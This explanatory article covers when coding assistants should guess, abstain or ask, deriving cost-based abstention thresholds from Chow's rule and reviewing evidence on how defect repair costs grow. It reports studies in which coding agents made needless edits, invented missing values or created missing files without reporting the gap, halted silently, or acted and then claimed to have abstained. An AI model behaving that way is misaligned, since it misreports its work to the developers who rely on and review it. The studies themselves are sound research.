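# When a coding assistant should decline to guess: setting abstention thresholds by the downstream cost of errors

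## Guessing, abstaining and asking in coding tools

A coding assistant is software that uses a large language model to write, change or review computer code. The code it produces can look plausible and still be wrong. When the assistant is unsure, it can guess and deliver the code anyway, abstain by withholding an answer or a code change that may be wrong, or ask the user for the missing fact. The best choice depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how much harm a wrong guess would do. That harm varies widely, since a mistake might stay on a programmer's screen for ten seconds or run in a billing system for weeks.

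Suppose a company wants its invoicing program to add a flat late fee of $25 to overdue invoices. The assistant finds a database column named `amount` with entries such as 24000, which could mean $24,000 or, if the unit is cents, $240. The payment company Stripe tells programmers in *Supported currencies* to send amounts in a currency's smallest unit, so 1000 charges 10 US dollars and 10 charges 10 Japanese yen. A program that passes its amounts straight to Stripe therefore holds cents, but one that converts them just before sending may hold dollars. The unit would not matter for a percentage fee, such as 2% of the amount, but for a flat fee the assistant has to add 25 if the column holds dollars and 2500 if it holds cents.

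### What abstaining looks like in each kind of tool

Inline completion tools suggest the next few lines as a programmer types, and the programmer can accept them with one key press. Abstaining here means showing nothing. The code editor Cursor runs its completion model more than 400 million times a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor shows a suggestion only when the model's confidence is high enough. They note that even a model with perfect knowledge sometimes could not tell what the programmer will do next. For Cursor, confidence means the chance that the programmer accepts the suggestion, which is not quite the same as the chance that the code is right.

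A chat assistant answers questions in a conversation, and the user copies whatever seems useful. It abstains in words, for instance by replying that it cannot tell which unit the `amount` column uses.

Repository agents do far more on their own. A repository is the full set of a project's files together with their history. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an agent that researches a repository, plans a change and edits the files in the background. Such an agent can abstain by stopping before the edit and reporting what it lacks, or by finishing without changing any working code. However, a maintainer who sees only an empty patch (a set of edits with nothing in it) cannot tell whether the agent was right to leave the code alone or failed to fix a bug. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of bugs that had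 already been fixed, so the right response was an empty patch. The agents made needless edits in 35 to 65% of cases, depending on the model. Yet when a faulty earlier fix had left the bug in place, one of the same models, Sonnet 4.6, made no meaningful edit in 71% of cases.

Automated repair systems propose patches for reported bugs. Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Abstain and Validate*, describe one at Google that can abstain at two points. Before any work starts, a language model estimates from the bug report how likely a repair is to succeed, and the system skips the bug if the estimate is too low. After an attempt, further checks hold back patches that look wrong. Either way, the bug stays with a human engineer. Automated review tools comment on changes that others have written, and they abstain by leaving no comment. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews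 and counting*, Copilot leaves no comments in 29% of its reviews. The developer cannot tell whether the tool found nothing or withheld a low-confidence comment.

### Asking, checking and stating a doubt

Unlike abstaining, asking a question lets the task continue. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, sort the reasons for pausing an agent by what is missing. A payroll agent told to "give Sarah a bonus" lacks an amount, a reason and perhaps a surname, and should ask for exactly those. An agent that cannot confirm the state of the system should run one limited check, and hand the task to a person if that doesn't confirm it. An agent about to make a high-impact change without clear approval should state the consequences and wait.

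For the invoices, the assistant should start with the limited check. If the code that calls the payment company multiplies `amount` by 100 before sending it, the column holds dollars, and the assistant can find this out in seconds. Asking takes some of a developer's attention and causes some delay, but it usually leads to a working late fee. Abstaining leaves the developer with the whole job. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, a set of test tasks for agents, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also count a clarifying question as abstention. That suits a test of whether agents hold back from harmful actions, but it combines two responses that place different burdens on the developer.

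Coding agents in daily use seem to pause mostly for input. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) lists the common reasons its agent Claude Code stopped work. It offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of stops, asked for diagnostic information or test results in 21%, and asked the user to clarify a vague request in 13%. It asked for missing credentials in 12% and for approval in 11%. Giving up on a task is not among the common reasons listed. The percentages are rough because a language model classified the stops, and Anthropic cautions that some questions may be unnecessary and some stops badly timed.

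The assistant could also write the code and state its doubt in a comment such as "assumes dollars". The wrong fee would still be in the program, and the comment helps only if somebody reads it in time. Liu and colleagues do not count a hedge as abstention if the agent still takes the critical action, and they do not count a silent halt either. They ran 17 models on tasks that an agent should not carry out as given, and 60% of runs ended in a proper refusal or question. In 20% the agent carried on, in 18% it held back without making that clear, and in just under 3% it acted and then claimed to have abstained.

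### The path of a code change

A change to shared code goes through several steps before it affects customers. The developer or agent edits a separate copy of the code, called a branch. Automatic tests run the program on sample inputs and check the results against the expected ones. The author then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the branch to the main version, and reviewers comment on it. Once the pull request is approved, it is merged, and in GitHub's documented workflow the changes then appear on the project's default branch. The merged code goes into use when it is released. Agents follow the same steps. According to the guide from Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, Copilot's agent runs builds and tests in an isolated environment and then opens a pull request for a person to review. GitHub holds the developer who merges the code accountable for the result, even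 if a model wrote part of it.

Suppose the `amount` column holds cents but the assistant guesses dollars. It adds 25 to every overdue invoice, so a customer who owes $240.00 is billed $240.25 instead of $265.00. A test that compares a whole invoice with a total worked out by hand will fail within minutes, and the fix is one line. But if the assistant also wrote the test, the test may expect 24025 and pass. A reviewer who knows the database may spot the error, which then takes a comment and a second round of work to fix, but if nobody spots it, the wrong invoices go out.

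Invoices with a late fee of 25 cents instead of $25 may go out for a long time, because no customer complains about so small a fee. The opposite mistake, adding 2500 to a column of dollars, would bill people an extra $2,500, and they would call the same day. Other code comes to rely on the 25-cent error. A colleague writes a function that waives the late fee by subtracting 25. The monthly report counts the late fees, multiplies by 25 and prints a dollar sign, so the accounts show income the company never received. After six weeks, someone has to fix the fee, the waiver, the report and every invoice sent in between, and decide whether to bill customers for the missing $24.75. Researchers disagree about how steeply repair costs generally rise with delay.

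Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested how often coding agents guess when they lack a value they need. For *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, they built tasks in which each edit depended on a value stored in another file, and then removed the values. In 17 of 46 runs, the agent said that it could not proceed. Agents that did not stop wrote placeholders, made up values or, in a few runs, created the missing file themselves. Whether an agent reported the gap depended almost entirely on the model. Claude Opus did so in all eight of its runs, and GPT-5 in none of its eight. The samples are small, but the spread between models is too wide to be due to chance.

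Each missing value in these tasks caused only the four tests that depended on it to fail. That result fits the design, since Mohammadi and colleagues made the groups of files independent and scored them at the end of one job. The waiver and the monthly report come later, from people and agents who use the existing code as a guide. In another experiment, Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents a written coding standard that contradicted working code in the same repository, on points such as whether to store money as whole cents or decimal fractions. The agents followed the standard in all 39 trials. They never chose the better practice when the standard required the worse one, but they chose it 33% of the time when they had no standard and only good code to imitate. If someone writes "amounts are in dollars" into the invoicing project's convention file, later agents will probably repeat the mistake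 wherever they handle money.

An assumption can also spread within a single run. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe an agent that makes an unverified assumption at its second step and builds each later step on it, typically without recording it. If the assumption is wrong, the reviewer sees edits that are consistent with each other but all wrong in the same way.

A similar unit error caused real losses in February 2026. Protos's *DeFi, meet Claude* reports that the cryptocurrency lending platform Moonwell merged a pull request that a contributor had written with Claude Opus 4.6. The code was meant to give the dollar price of a token called cbETH, but it left out the conversion from ether to dollars and returned about $1.12 when the market price was about $2,200. Borrowers lost 1,096 cbETH of collateral, and Moonwell was left with $1.78 million of bad debt. Monitoring picked up the discrepancy,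 but any correction had to wait for a five-day vote and delay period. No test checked whether the price was sensible. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, the auditor who first blamed the model later softened that view and conceded that senior developers could have made the same mistake. The invoice error becomes expensive over weeks, but this one was expensive at once because other people's money depended on the number and nobody could change it quickly. Abstention would have prevented the loss only if the model had had low confidence in the faulty code.

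A company's risk from wrong changes depends on how many get past its tests and reviewers into production, the version that customers use. If tests stop 60 of every 100 wrong changes and reviewers stop another 25, the remaining 15 reach production, an escape rate of 15%.

### Confidence and how to judge it

Machine-learning researchers have studied programs that may decline to answer since 1970. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), describes such a program as a predictor, which produces the answer, and a rejector, which decides whether to release it. A common rejector compares a confidence score *c* with a threshold *τ* and releases the answer only if *c* is high enough. The paper distinguishes two reasons for rejecting, ambiguity and novelty. An input is ambiguous when the available information does not determine the answer, and further training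 examples may not help. An input is novel when it is too unlike the training data. The late fee is a case of ambiguity until the assistant reads the payment code. A company's private programming framework would be a case of novelty, where missing information can also matter more than skill. Mohammadi and colleagues tested models on invented programming libraries. Working from memory, the models never completed an update in 154 trials, but with the rules and source code in the prompt, they met at least 9 of 12 requirements in 299 of 300 trials.

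Confidence is a number meant to estimate the probability that an answer or patch is right. It may come from the probabilities that the model assigns to each fragment of text it writes, from a percentage that the model states in words, or from a second model that judges the work of the first. Take five patches:

| Patch | Confidence | Right? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes |
| B | 0.8 | yes |
| C | 0.7 | no |
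| D | 0.6 | yes |
| E | 0.3 | no |

Coverage is the share of cases in which the assistant answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. With no threshold, the assistant delivers all five patches, so coverage is 100% and selective risk is 40%. A threshold of 0.5 removes patch E, reducing coverage to 80% and selective risk to 25%. A threshold of 0.75 leaves only A and B, reducing coverage to 40% and selective risk to zero. Google's repair system had the same tradeoff on 174 real bugs. A strict combination of filters raised the success rate of a single attempt from 11% to 53%, but passed patches for fewer bugs.

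Discrimination is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Pairing each right patch in the table with each wrong one gives six pairs. The right patch scores higher in every pair except one, where D scores below C, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

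Calibration is how closely an assistant's confidence matches how often it is right. If an assistant gives 100 answers a confidence of 80% and 80 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 points. Good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination. An assistant that attaches 70% to every answer and is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5, so its scores can't be used to choose which answers to withhold. Scores can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. Halving every score in the table would leave the ranking unchanged, but a threshold of 0.5 would then block all five patches.

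Cambronero and colleagues argue that abstention doesn't require strict calibration as long as repairs that are more likely to be correct get higher scores. That holds for a team that chooses its cut-off from past results or reviews only the top tenth of patches. But a threshold derived from costs is a probability, so comparing a score with it makes sense only if the score can also be read as a probability.

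The company needs three estimates to set such a threshold for the late fee. The first is the error cost, which is the average total cost of repair and damage from a wrong guess, whatever the stage at which someone catches it. The second is the cost of abstaining, perhaps an hour of a developer's time and the fees that go uncollected while the feature waits. The third is the probability that the guess is right. A confidence of 0.7 in "dollars" is useful only if guesses with that score turn out right about seven times in ten. Decision theory combines the three into a rule for when to write the code, and the higher the error cost, the more confidence the rule requires.

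## Theory: how the cost of errors sets the threshold

The rule comes from C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation who in 1957 was working on machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on checks and other business documents. When worn printing made a character ambiguous, the machine could either name its best guess or reject the character. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957), Chow worked out when it should reject, and *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) analysed the tradeoff between errors and rejections. Both papers are reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Machine-learning researchers now call the result Chow's rule, and it applies beyond character recognition.

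### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the assistant's best guess is right. Relative to a right answer, which costs 0, abstaining costs *A* and a wrong answer costs *E* on average.

If the assistant abstains, the cost is *A* whatever the truth turns out to be. If it answers, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *E*. Answering is at least as good as abstaining when

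(1 − *p*) × *E* ≤ *A*

Dividing both sides by *E* and rearranging gives

*p* ≥ 1 − *A*/*E*

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on the cost ratio *E*/*A*, so the company can measure both costs in hours or both in dollars. If a wrong late fee costs ten times as much as leaving the job to a developer, the assistant should write the code only when its guess is at least 90% likely to be right.

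If a wrong answer costs less than abstaining, the threshold is below zero and the assistant should always answer. Inline completion comes close to this when a programmer can dismiss a bad suggestion at a glance. If a wrong answer costs one to two times as much as abstaining, the threshold lies between 0 and 0.5, so the assistant should deliver some guesses that are probably wrong. Like most studies, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) leaves out such cases because the aim is to avoid harmful mistakes.

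Chow also allowed a right answer to have a cost. Somebody usually has to read a patch even if it is right. Suppose the cost ratio is 10, with *A* = 1 and *E* = 10, and reading each delivered patch adds a cost of 0.3. A right answer now costs 0.3 and a wrong one 10.3. In Chow's general formula, the threshold is 1 minus the extra cost of abstaining over a right answer, divided by the extra cost of a wrong answer over a right one. That is 1 − 0.7/10, or 0.93 instead of 0.90. The threshold rises because nobody has to read a patch that the assistant withheld.

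### The same rule written as points

Researchers who test language models usually award points instead of counting costs. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses a scheme that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)λ points on average, which is at least as many as abstaining earns when *p* ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

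This is Chow's rule in another form. Compared with a right answer, abstaining loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 + λ. Treating these losses as costs gives *A* = 1 and *E* = 1 + λ, so the threshold 1 − *A*/*E* equals 1 − 1/(1 + λ), which is λ/(1 + λ). The penalty λ is therefore one less than the cost ratio *E*/*A*.

| Cost ratio *E*/*A* | Penalty λ | Threshold | Right answers lost per error avoided, at the threshold |
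|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.99 | 99 |

The last column shows how many right answers abstaining gives up for each error avoided. If ten answers each have a 90% chance of being right, on average nine are right and one is wrong, so withholding all ten gives up nine right answers to avoid one error. At a cost ratio of 10, withholding them is as good as answering. Chow's 1970 paper proves the general rule: as the threshold rises, the error rate falls by *A*/*E* for each unit of extra rejection. The first abstentions therefore remove many errors, and later ones remove fewer and fewer.

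The table also shows that high thresholds require fine distinctions between levels of confidence. Moving from a cost ratio of 10 to one of 100 raises the threshold by only nine points, but it cuts the acceptable chance of error from 10% to 1%. An assistant that cannot tell a 95% guess from a 99% guess cannot apply the higher threshold.

A scoring scheme can build the wrong cost ratio into a test or training run. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that test instructions state a threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake, which is the formula above solved for the penalty. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of about 0.67, so a model that followed the stated threshold would abstain too often to maximize its expected score.

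In training, a common reward is +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this reward implicitly sets the threshold at 0.5. A company whose errors cost ten times as much as its abstentions would have to deduct 9 points for a wrong answer to raise the threshold to 0.9.

### Adding up the cost of an error

The error cost *E* is an average over the stages at which somebody may catch a wrong patch:

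*E* = *s*₁*c*₁ + *s*₂*c*₂ + *s*₃*c*₃

Here *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ are the shares of wrong patches first caught in tests, in review and in production, and *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ are the average costs at those stages. The shares must add up to 1. An error that reaches production and is never found counts toward the production share, because it does damage even if nobody repairs it.

For the late fee, let abstaining cost 1 unit, which might stand for an hour of a developer's time and the delay to the feature. Suppose tests catch 70% of wrong patches at a cost of 2 units each, and reviewers catch another 25% at a cost of 5. The remaining 5% reach production. If a production error costs 100 units, then

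*E* = 0.70 × 2 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.05 × 100 = 1.40 + 1.25 + 5.00 = 7.65

and the threshold is 1 − 1/7.65, or 0.87. The errors that escape are one in twenty, but they account for almost two thirds of the error cost.

If a production error costs only 6 units, the last term falls from 5.00 to 0.30, which lowers *E* from 7.65 to 2.95 and puts the threshold at 0.66. An assistant with a confidence of 0.7 in "dollars" should then write the code, because its expected cost of answering is 0.3 × 2.95 = 0.89, compared with 1 for abstaining. Under the higher estimate, the expected cost of answering is 0.3 × 7.65 = 2.30, so the assistant should abstain. Whether it should answer therefore depends on how fast repair costs grow, which people disagree about.

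The escape rate affects how much their disagreement matters. The next table keeps the reviewers' share at 25% and varies the split of errors between tests and production.

| Escape rate | Caught in tests | *E* if production costs 6 | Threshold | *E* if production costs 100 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 2.75 | 0.64 | 2.75 | 0.64 |
| 5% | 70% | 2.95 | 0.66 | 7.65 | 0.87 |
| 20% | 55% | 3.55 | 0.72 | 22.35 | 0.96 |

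The dispute over cost growth matters most where errors escape. If none escape, the production cost drops out and both sides get the same threshold. Their thresholds are 21 points apart at an escape rate of 5% and 24 points apart at 20%. The acceptable chance of error shows the difference better, because thresholds crowd together as they approach 1. At an escape rate of 5%, it is 34% on the low estimate and 13% on the high one. At 20%, it is 28% and 4.5%, so the side with the low estimate would tolerate six times as much risk as the other.

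The company can also use the formula to see how better tests would lower the threshold. If production errors cost 100 units and better tests cut the escape rate from 20% to 5%, the threshold falls from 0.96 to 0.87, and the assistant can deliver many patches it would otherwise withhold.

### What passing the tests changes

An assistant can often run the tests before it decides whether to deliver a patch. A pass makes the patch more likely to be right, but it also changes the kind of error that may remain.

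Suppose 100 patches each have a confidence of 0.80, and 80 are right and 20 are wrong. If right patches always pass the tests and the tests catch 70% of the wrong ones, 14 patches fail and 86 pass. Of those 86, 80 are right, so confidence in a patch that passes rises from 0.80 to 0.93.

That is above the earlier threshold of 0.87, which no longer applies because it was based on an error cost that included the 14 low-cost errors the tests have now removed. Of the six wrong patches that remain, reviewers will catch five at a cost of 5 units each, and one will reach production at a cost of 100. The average cost of a remaining error is therefore 125/6, or 20.8 units, which raises the threshold to 0.95. A patch falls below the threshold both before the tests (0.80 against 0.87) and after passing them (0.93 against 0.95).

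The same thing happens at review. After reviewers catch five wrong patches, 80 of the remaining 81 are right, so confidence is 0.988. But the only errors left are production errors, which cost 100 units each, so the threshold is 0.99. If production errors cost 6 units instead, the patch would clear the threshold at the start and again after the tests, when the threshold would be 0.81.

If the assistant runs the tests itself before delivery and abstains when they fail, each error they catch costs 1 unit for the abstention instead of 2 for a failed delivery. The confidence it needs before the tests falls only from 0.87 to 0.86, even if running them costs nothing, because tests that catch mainly low-cost errors leave most of the risk in place.

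A passing test is even weaker evidence if the assistant wrote it from the same assumption as the code, like the invoice test that expects 24025. Such a test catches none of the errors that come from that assumption, so confidence stays at 0.80 and the errors go on to reviewers and customers. If reviewers catch five in six of them, as they did above, the threshold is 0.95 from the start.

An agent that works in steps can repeat the comparison at each one. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) develops such a rule for language models that reason at length before they answer. At each point in the text, the model estimates its expected reward for continuing and abstains if that estimate is below the fixed reward for abstaining. The paper proves that the rule is optimal under idealised conditions. In the late fee example, reading the payment code is one such step for the agent, and it may move the confidence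 in "dollars" from 0.7 to nearly 0 or nearly 1. The comparison leaves out time the agent has already used, because that time is the same whichever option it chooses.

### Costs that vary from case to case

One company can need very different thresholds for different pieces of code. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) write Chow's rule with an abstention cost *c*(*x*) that depends on the case *x*. They set the cost of an error to 1, so *c*(*x*) corresponds to *A*/*E* and the assistant answers when its probability of being right exceeds 1 − *c*(*x*). The same rule applies to a typo in a log message and a missing price conversion in a lending contract, but with different values of *c*(*x*).

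An error in price code left Moonwell with $1.78 million of bad debt. Suppose that withholding the code would have cost $1,000 of a developer's time, and that tests and reviewers would have caught 95% of such errors at negligible cost. The average error would still have cost $89,000, or 89 times the cost of abstaining, so the threshold would have been 0.989. Without effective tests or review, it would have been 0.9994.

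The cost can also depend on which wrong answer the assistant gives. Chow (1957) notes that reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine, and so assigns each possible confusion its own cost. The machine calculates the expected cost of each answer and of rejecting, then picks the option with the lowest expected cost.

The late fee has the same asymmetry, because customers would report an extra $2,500 much sooner than a fee of 25 cents. Suppose a wrong guess of dollars costs 20 units on average and a wrong guess of cents costs only 5. The threshold is then 0.95 for guessing dollars and 0.80 for guessing cents. At 0.85 confidence, the assistant should write the code if it guesses cents and abstain if it guesses dollars.

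The asymmetry can make the less likely answer the better guess. If the assistant is 70% sure of dollars, the expected cost is 0.3 × 20 = 6 units for guessing dollars and 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 units for guessing cents. If it had to answer, it should guess cents, but abstaining costs only 1 unit, so it should abstain.

Some answers can be wrong by different amounts. For example, an assistant's prediction of how much memory a job will need may be off by 1% or by a factor of ten. The choice still depends on whether answering or abstaining has the lower expected cost. Cheng and colleagues show that when the cost of an error is the square of its size, the best policy is to abstain if the variance of the true value exceeds the cost of abstaining. They add that this variance is usually unknown and hard to estimate.

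### Capping the error rate or fixing the coverage

Many teams would rather not assign a cost to abstaining. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives one reason, which is that the costs of errors and abstentions may be in different units. A wrong invoice loses customers' money and trust, while an abstention takes a developer's attention. A team can avoid the comparison by capping selective risk, for example by requiring that at most 25% of delivered patches are wrong, and then answering as often as the cap allows. Or it can fix coverage, for example at 60% if reviewers only have time for that share of the patches, and minimize selective risk.

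Franc and colleagues prove that these two aims and the cost-based aim lead to the same kind of policy: the assistant gives its best answer if its risk of error is below a cut-off and abstains if it is above. The policies differ only in how the cut-off is found. When the risk is exactly at the cut-off, the assistant may need to choose at random whether to answer, so that it meets the cap or the coverage exactly.

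Suppose a team's patches come in five equally common types, A to E, whose true probabilities of being right are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. These are the confidence scores of the five patches in the earlier table. If the team fixes coverage at 60%, it delivers types A, B and C and has a selective risk of 20%. If it caps selective risk at 25%, it can also deliver type D, because the average risk of the four types is 25%.

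Type D, however, has a 40% chance of being wrong. The cap applies to the average, so very safe patches can offset risky ones. In the notation of Franc and colleagues, the cut-off on an individual answer's risk is the cap plus an amount *b* that is never negative. With a cap of 30%, the best policy delivers all of the first four types and a random half of type E, which is wrong 70% of the time. The expected number of errors is then 1.35 in 4.5 deliveries, or exactly 30%.

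Chow's rule does not allow this, because it accepts or rejects each answer based on that answer's own risk. Chow showed in 1970 that selective risk under the rule can never exceed *A*/*E*. A team that accepts at most a 25% risk on any one patch should therefore set the threshold at 0.75. It would then deliver only types A and B, with a selective risk of 15%.

Every threshold implies a cost ratio, even if the team never chose one. A threshold of 0.6, which lets type D through, implies a ratio of 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5. If errors actually cost 7.65 times as much as abstentions, as in the invoice example, the team should deliver only type A. For one patch of each type, the expected cost would then be 4.8 units, compared with 8.7 under the 25% cap. A team that prefers a cap can check it by calculating the implied ratio and judging whether it is realistic.

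Fixed coverage has a different weakness because its threshold shifts with the quality of the available patches. In a week of hard bugs, a team that always sends the best 60% to reviewers will send them worse patches than usual. Fixing coverage is more useful for comparing two assistants, since an assistant can lower its error rate by answering less often. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) calls Chow's cost threshold an optimal reject rule and traces comparisons at equal coverage to research on selective classification. Chow's 1957 paper already poses a problem closely related to fixing coverage, which is to find the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate.

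### Known costs and separate decisions

Chow's rule gives the lowest expected cost if the company knows the costs, the confidence is the true probability of being right, and each case can be decided separately. The company probably knows the cost of a failed test quite well and the cost of a production error only roughly.

Deciding cases separately can go wrong even when the probabilities are correct. Suppose the assistant has to edit ten functions that all handle the `amount` column, and it is 90% sure that the column holds dollars. The threshold for each function is 0.87, so it writes all ten edits. But all ten depend on the same guess, which a developer could settle by checking the column once. If that check costs 1 unit, abstaining costs 1 unit in total, while a wrong guess costs 76.5. The threshold for the shared guess is therefore 0.987, and the assistant should not write any of the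 edits yet.

If the costs of the ten edits simply add up, the expected cost doesn't depend on whether the edits are right or wrong together. The answer changes because one lookup serves for all ten. Costs can also fail to add up, as when the late-fee waiver and the monthly report came to depend on the original mistake. Abstentions can interact too, since a developer who receives fifty withheld patches in a day takes longer over each than one who receives two.

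### When the probabilities are estimates

An assistant's true probability of being right is unknown, so it must rely on a confidence score, and a score that is too high can lead it to answer when it should abstain. If the true probability *p* is below the threshold, the expected loss from answering exceeds that from abstaining by (1 − *p*)*E* − *A*, which is *E* times the distance between the threshold and *p*. With *E* = 7.65 and a threshold of 0.87, delivering a patch with a true probability of 0.85 adds only about 0.15 units of expected loss, while delivering one with a true probability of 0.50 adds 2.8. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* scores models' decisions by the same distance, but uses the model's stated confidence in place of the unknown true probability.

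An error in an estimated probability matters only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. Charoenphakdee and colleagues give the example of a threshold of 0.8, where it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. They conclude that a system doesn't have to estimate probabilities if it can learn which side of the threshold each case is on, and their method trains classifiers directly for that decision. The drawback for a coding assistant is that the threshold changes with the error cost, so a classifier trained for a cost ratio of 10 doesn't determine when to abstain at a ratio of 100.

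If every score were too high in the same way, the company could correct for it by raising the threshold. Correction is harder when the same score means different things for different answers. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer.

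Suppose a score of 0.90 means a 95% chance of being right for database queries but only 75% for payment code. With *E* = 7.65, the expected cost of delivering is 0.38 units for a query and 1.91 for a payment patch. If both score 0.90, a single threshold either delivers both, at a total cost of 2.30 units, or withholds both, at a cost of 2. Delivering only the query costs 1.38. A separate threshold for each kind of code makes this possible, but the company needs enough past cases of each kind to set them.

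Past cases can make errors look too rare if the company uses the same ones for building and testing. In their 1971 paper *Estimation of Classification Error*, in Agrawala's collection, Fukunaga and Kessell built classifiers to separate two classes of simulated data, modelled on measurements of the letters A and B, with 100 samples of each class. When they tested one type of classifier on the samples they had used to build it, it misclassified an average of 0.1%. When they left each sample out of the building step before testing on it, the average was 2.9%. At a cost ratio of 100, the acceptable chance of error is 1%, so the first figure would justify answering in an average case and the second would not.

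Chow's theory offers a check on the scores. If they are true probabilities, they predict how many errors to expect, without anyone inspecting the answers. The five scores in the earlier table predict 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.7 wrong patches, and two were wrong. With several hundred patches, a large gap between the predicted and actual number of errors would show that the scores are inaccurate. Chow recommended a similar comparison in 1970 for testing the assumptions behind a recognition system. In 1972 Fukunaga and Kessell found that this method predicts too few errors when a system's probabilities come from estimated parameters. The size of the shortfall depends on how many samples the designer had for each measured feature. An assistant whose probabilities have the same bias would answer too often, and each extra wrong answer would do the most harm in the code where the threshold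 is highest.

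## Project records: does a defect cost more to fix the later it is found?

In the late fee example, the assumed cost of a production error decided whether the threshold was 0.66 or 0.87. Many programmers would assume a high cost, because a well-known rule holds that a late fix costs about 100 times as much as an early one. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) use the term "delayed issue effect" for the general claim that a defect takes much more effort to fix the longer it stays in the software. When asked about 11 common beliefs, professional developers agreed most strongly that errors in requirements cost the most to fix in production and the least early on. Only 16 developers answered that question, but 30 researchers also tended to agree.

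The growth factor is the cost of a late fix divided by the cost of an early one. It differs from the cost ratio, which compares the cost of an error with that of an abstention. Published growth factors range from about 1 to well over 100. The best-documented ones are low, but they come mostly from small projects and don't cover fixes made after delivery.

### From Boehm's curve to the rule of 100

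Barry Boehm, an engineer at the aerospace company TRW, first reported in 1976 that defects cost more to fix the later they are found. His book *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) combined data on large systems from TRW, IBM, the telephone company GTE and Bell Labs. It plotted the relative cost of fixing an error against the phase in which it was found, from requirements, where a team decides what the software must do, through design, coding and testing to operation. On larger projects the cost rose about 100-fold before delivery, while the curve for small projects was flatter. A widely copied version of the chart has a 40-fold rise between requirements and acceptance testing, in which users try the software.

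Menzies and colleagues could not check these figures, because the original studies did not publish their data points. The TRW and GTE papers also do not make clear whether cost meant working time or money. Later authors mostly repeated Boehm. In 2001, he and Victor Basili put the effect first in a list of ten findings about software defects. That list and three popular books together have more than 14,500 citations, and the evidence in all four traces back to the 1981 book.

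Some of the apparent support was even weaker. A 2004 NASA report by Stecklein and colleagues lists nine studies of the cost of errors. Menzies and colleagues looked up each one and found that only Boehm's book was based on real project data. Four were fictitious examples, one was a pen-and-paper exercise, and one extrapolated from defect counts on a single project. The other two had no traceable data, and one of them was the source of the largest ratio in the list, 1 to 1,000.

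### The IBM figures

In the most exact version of the rule, an error costs 1 unit to fix if found during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. Articles usually credit these ratios to a study by the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". They became widely known through Roger Pressman's textbook *Software Engineering: A Practitioner's Approach*, which cites 1981 course notes from the institute.

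Laurent Bossavit, a programmer who investigates well-known claims about software, looked for the study and found no research behind the ratios. The institute was a training unit for managers and computing professionals. Hillel Wayne, who teaches mathematical methods of checking software, describes the search in Computer Things' *I ****ing hate Science* (2021). Wayne concludes that the study does not exist and that, as far as anybody knows, somebody made up the chart.

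That may go slightly too far, since an instructor could have taken the numbers from real IBM projects. But nobody can now find out which projects those were, what counted as a defect or how anyone measured the cost. If the data existed, they date from 1981 or earlier. A company therefore has no good reason to use 60 or 100 in its error cost based on these ratios.

In *Diseased disciplines*, Bossavit describes a similar problem with another popular source, a set of slides that Robert Grady presented in 1999. Authors cite the slides for a chart in which a requirements defect costs more to fix the later it is found. Grady's own chart covered only defects found after release, and compared them by the phase in which they were introduced. It therefore shows that mistakes in specifications cost more to fix after release than mistakes in code, but not how much finding them earlier would have saved.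 The fix times are also doubtful, because Grady wrote in a 1989 article, apparently about the same study, that they had not been recorded accurately and that he had used averages from other studies.

### Evidence for large and small growth

Menzies and colleagues identified nine sources that drew on real projects. Four are the company datasets in Boehm's book. Baziuk's 1995 report on the telecommunications company Nortel found that costs rose exponentially from fixing software in system test to patching it in the field. In 2002, Westland fitted an exponential curve to the cost of localization errors, which arise when a team adapts software for another country or language. Stecklein and colleagues' estimates from five NASA projects matched Boehm's curve. In 2007, Reifer reported exponential cost growth at 19 organizations with the highest process maturity rating, although the figures seem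 to come from survey answers.

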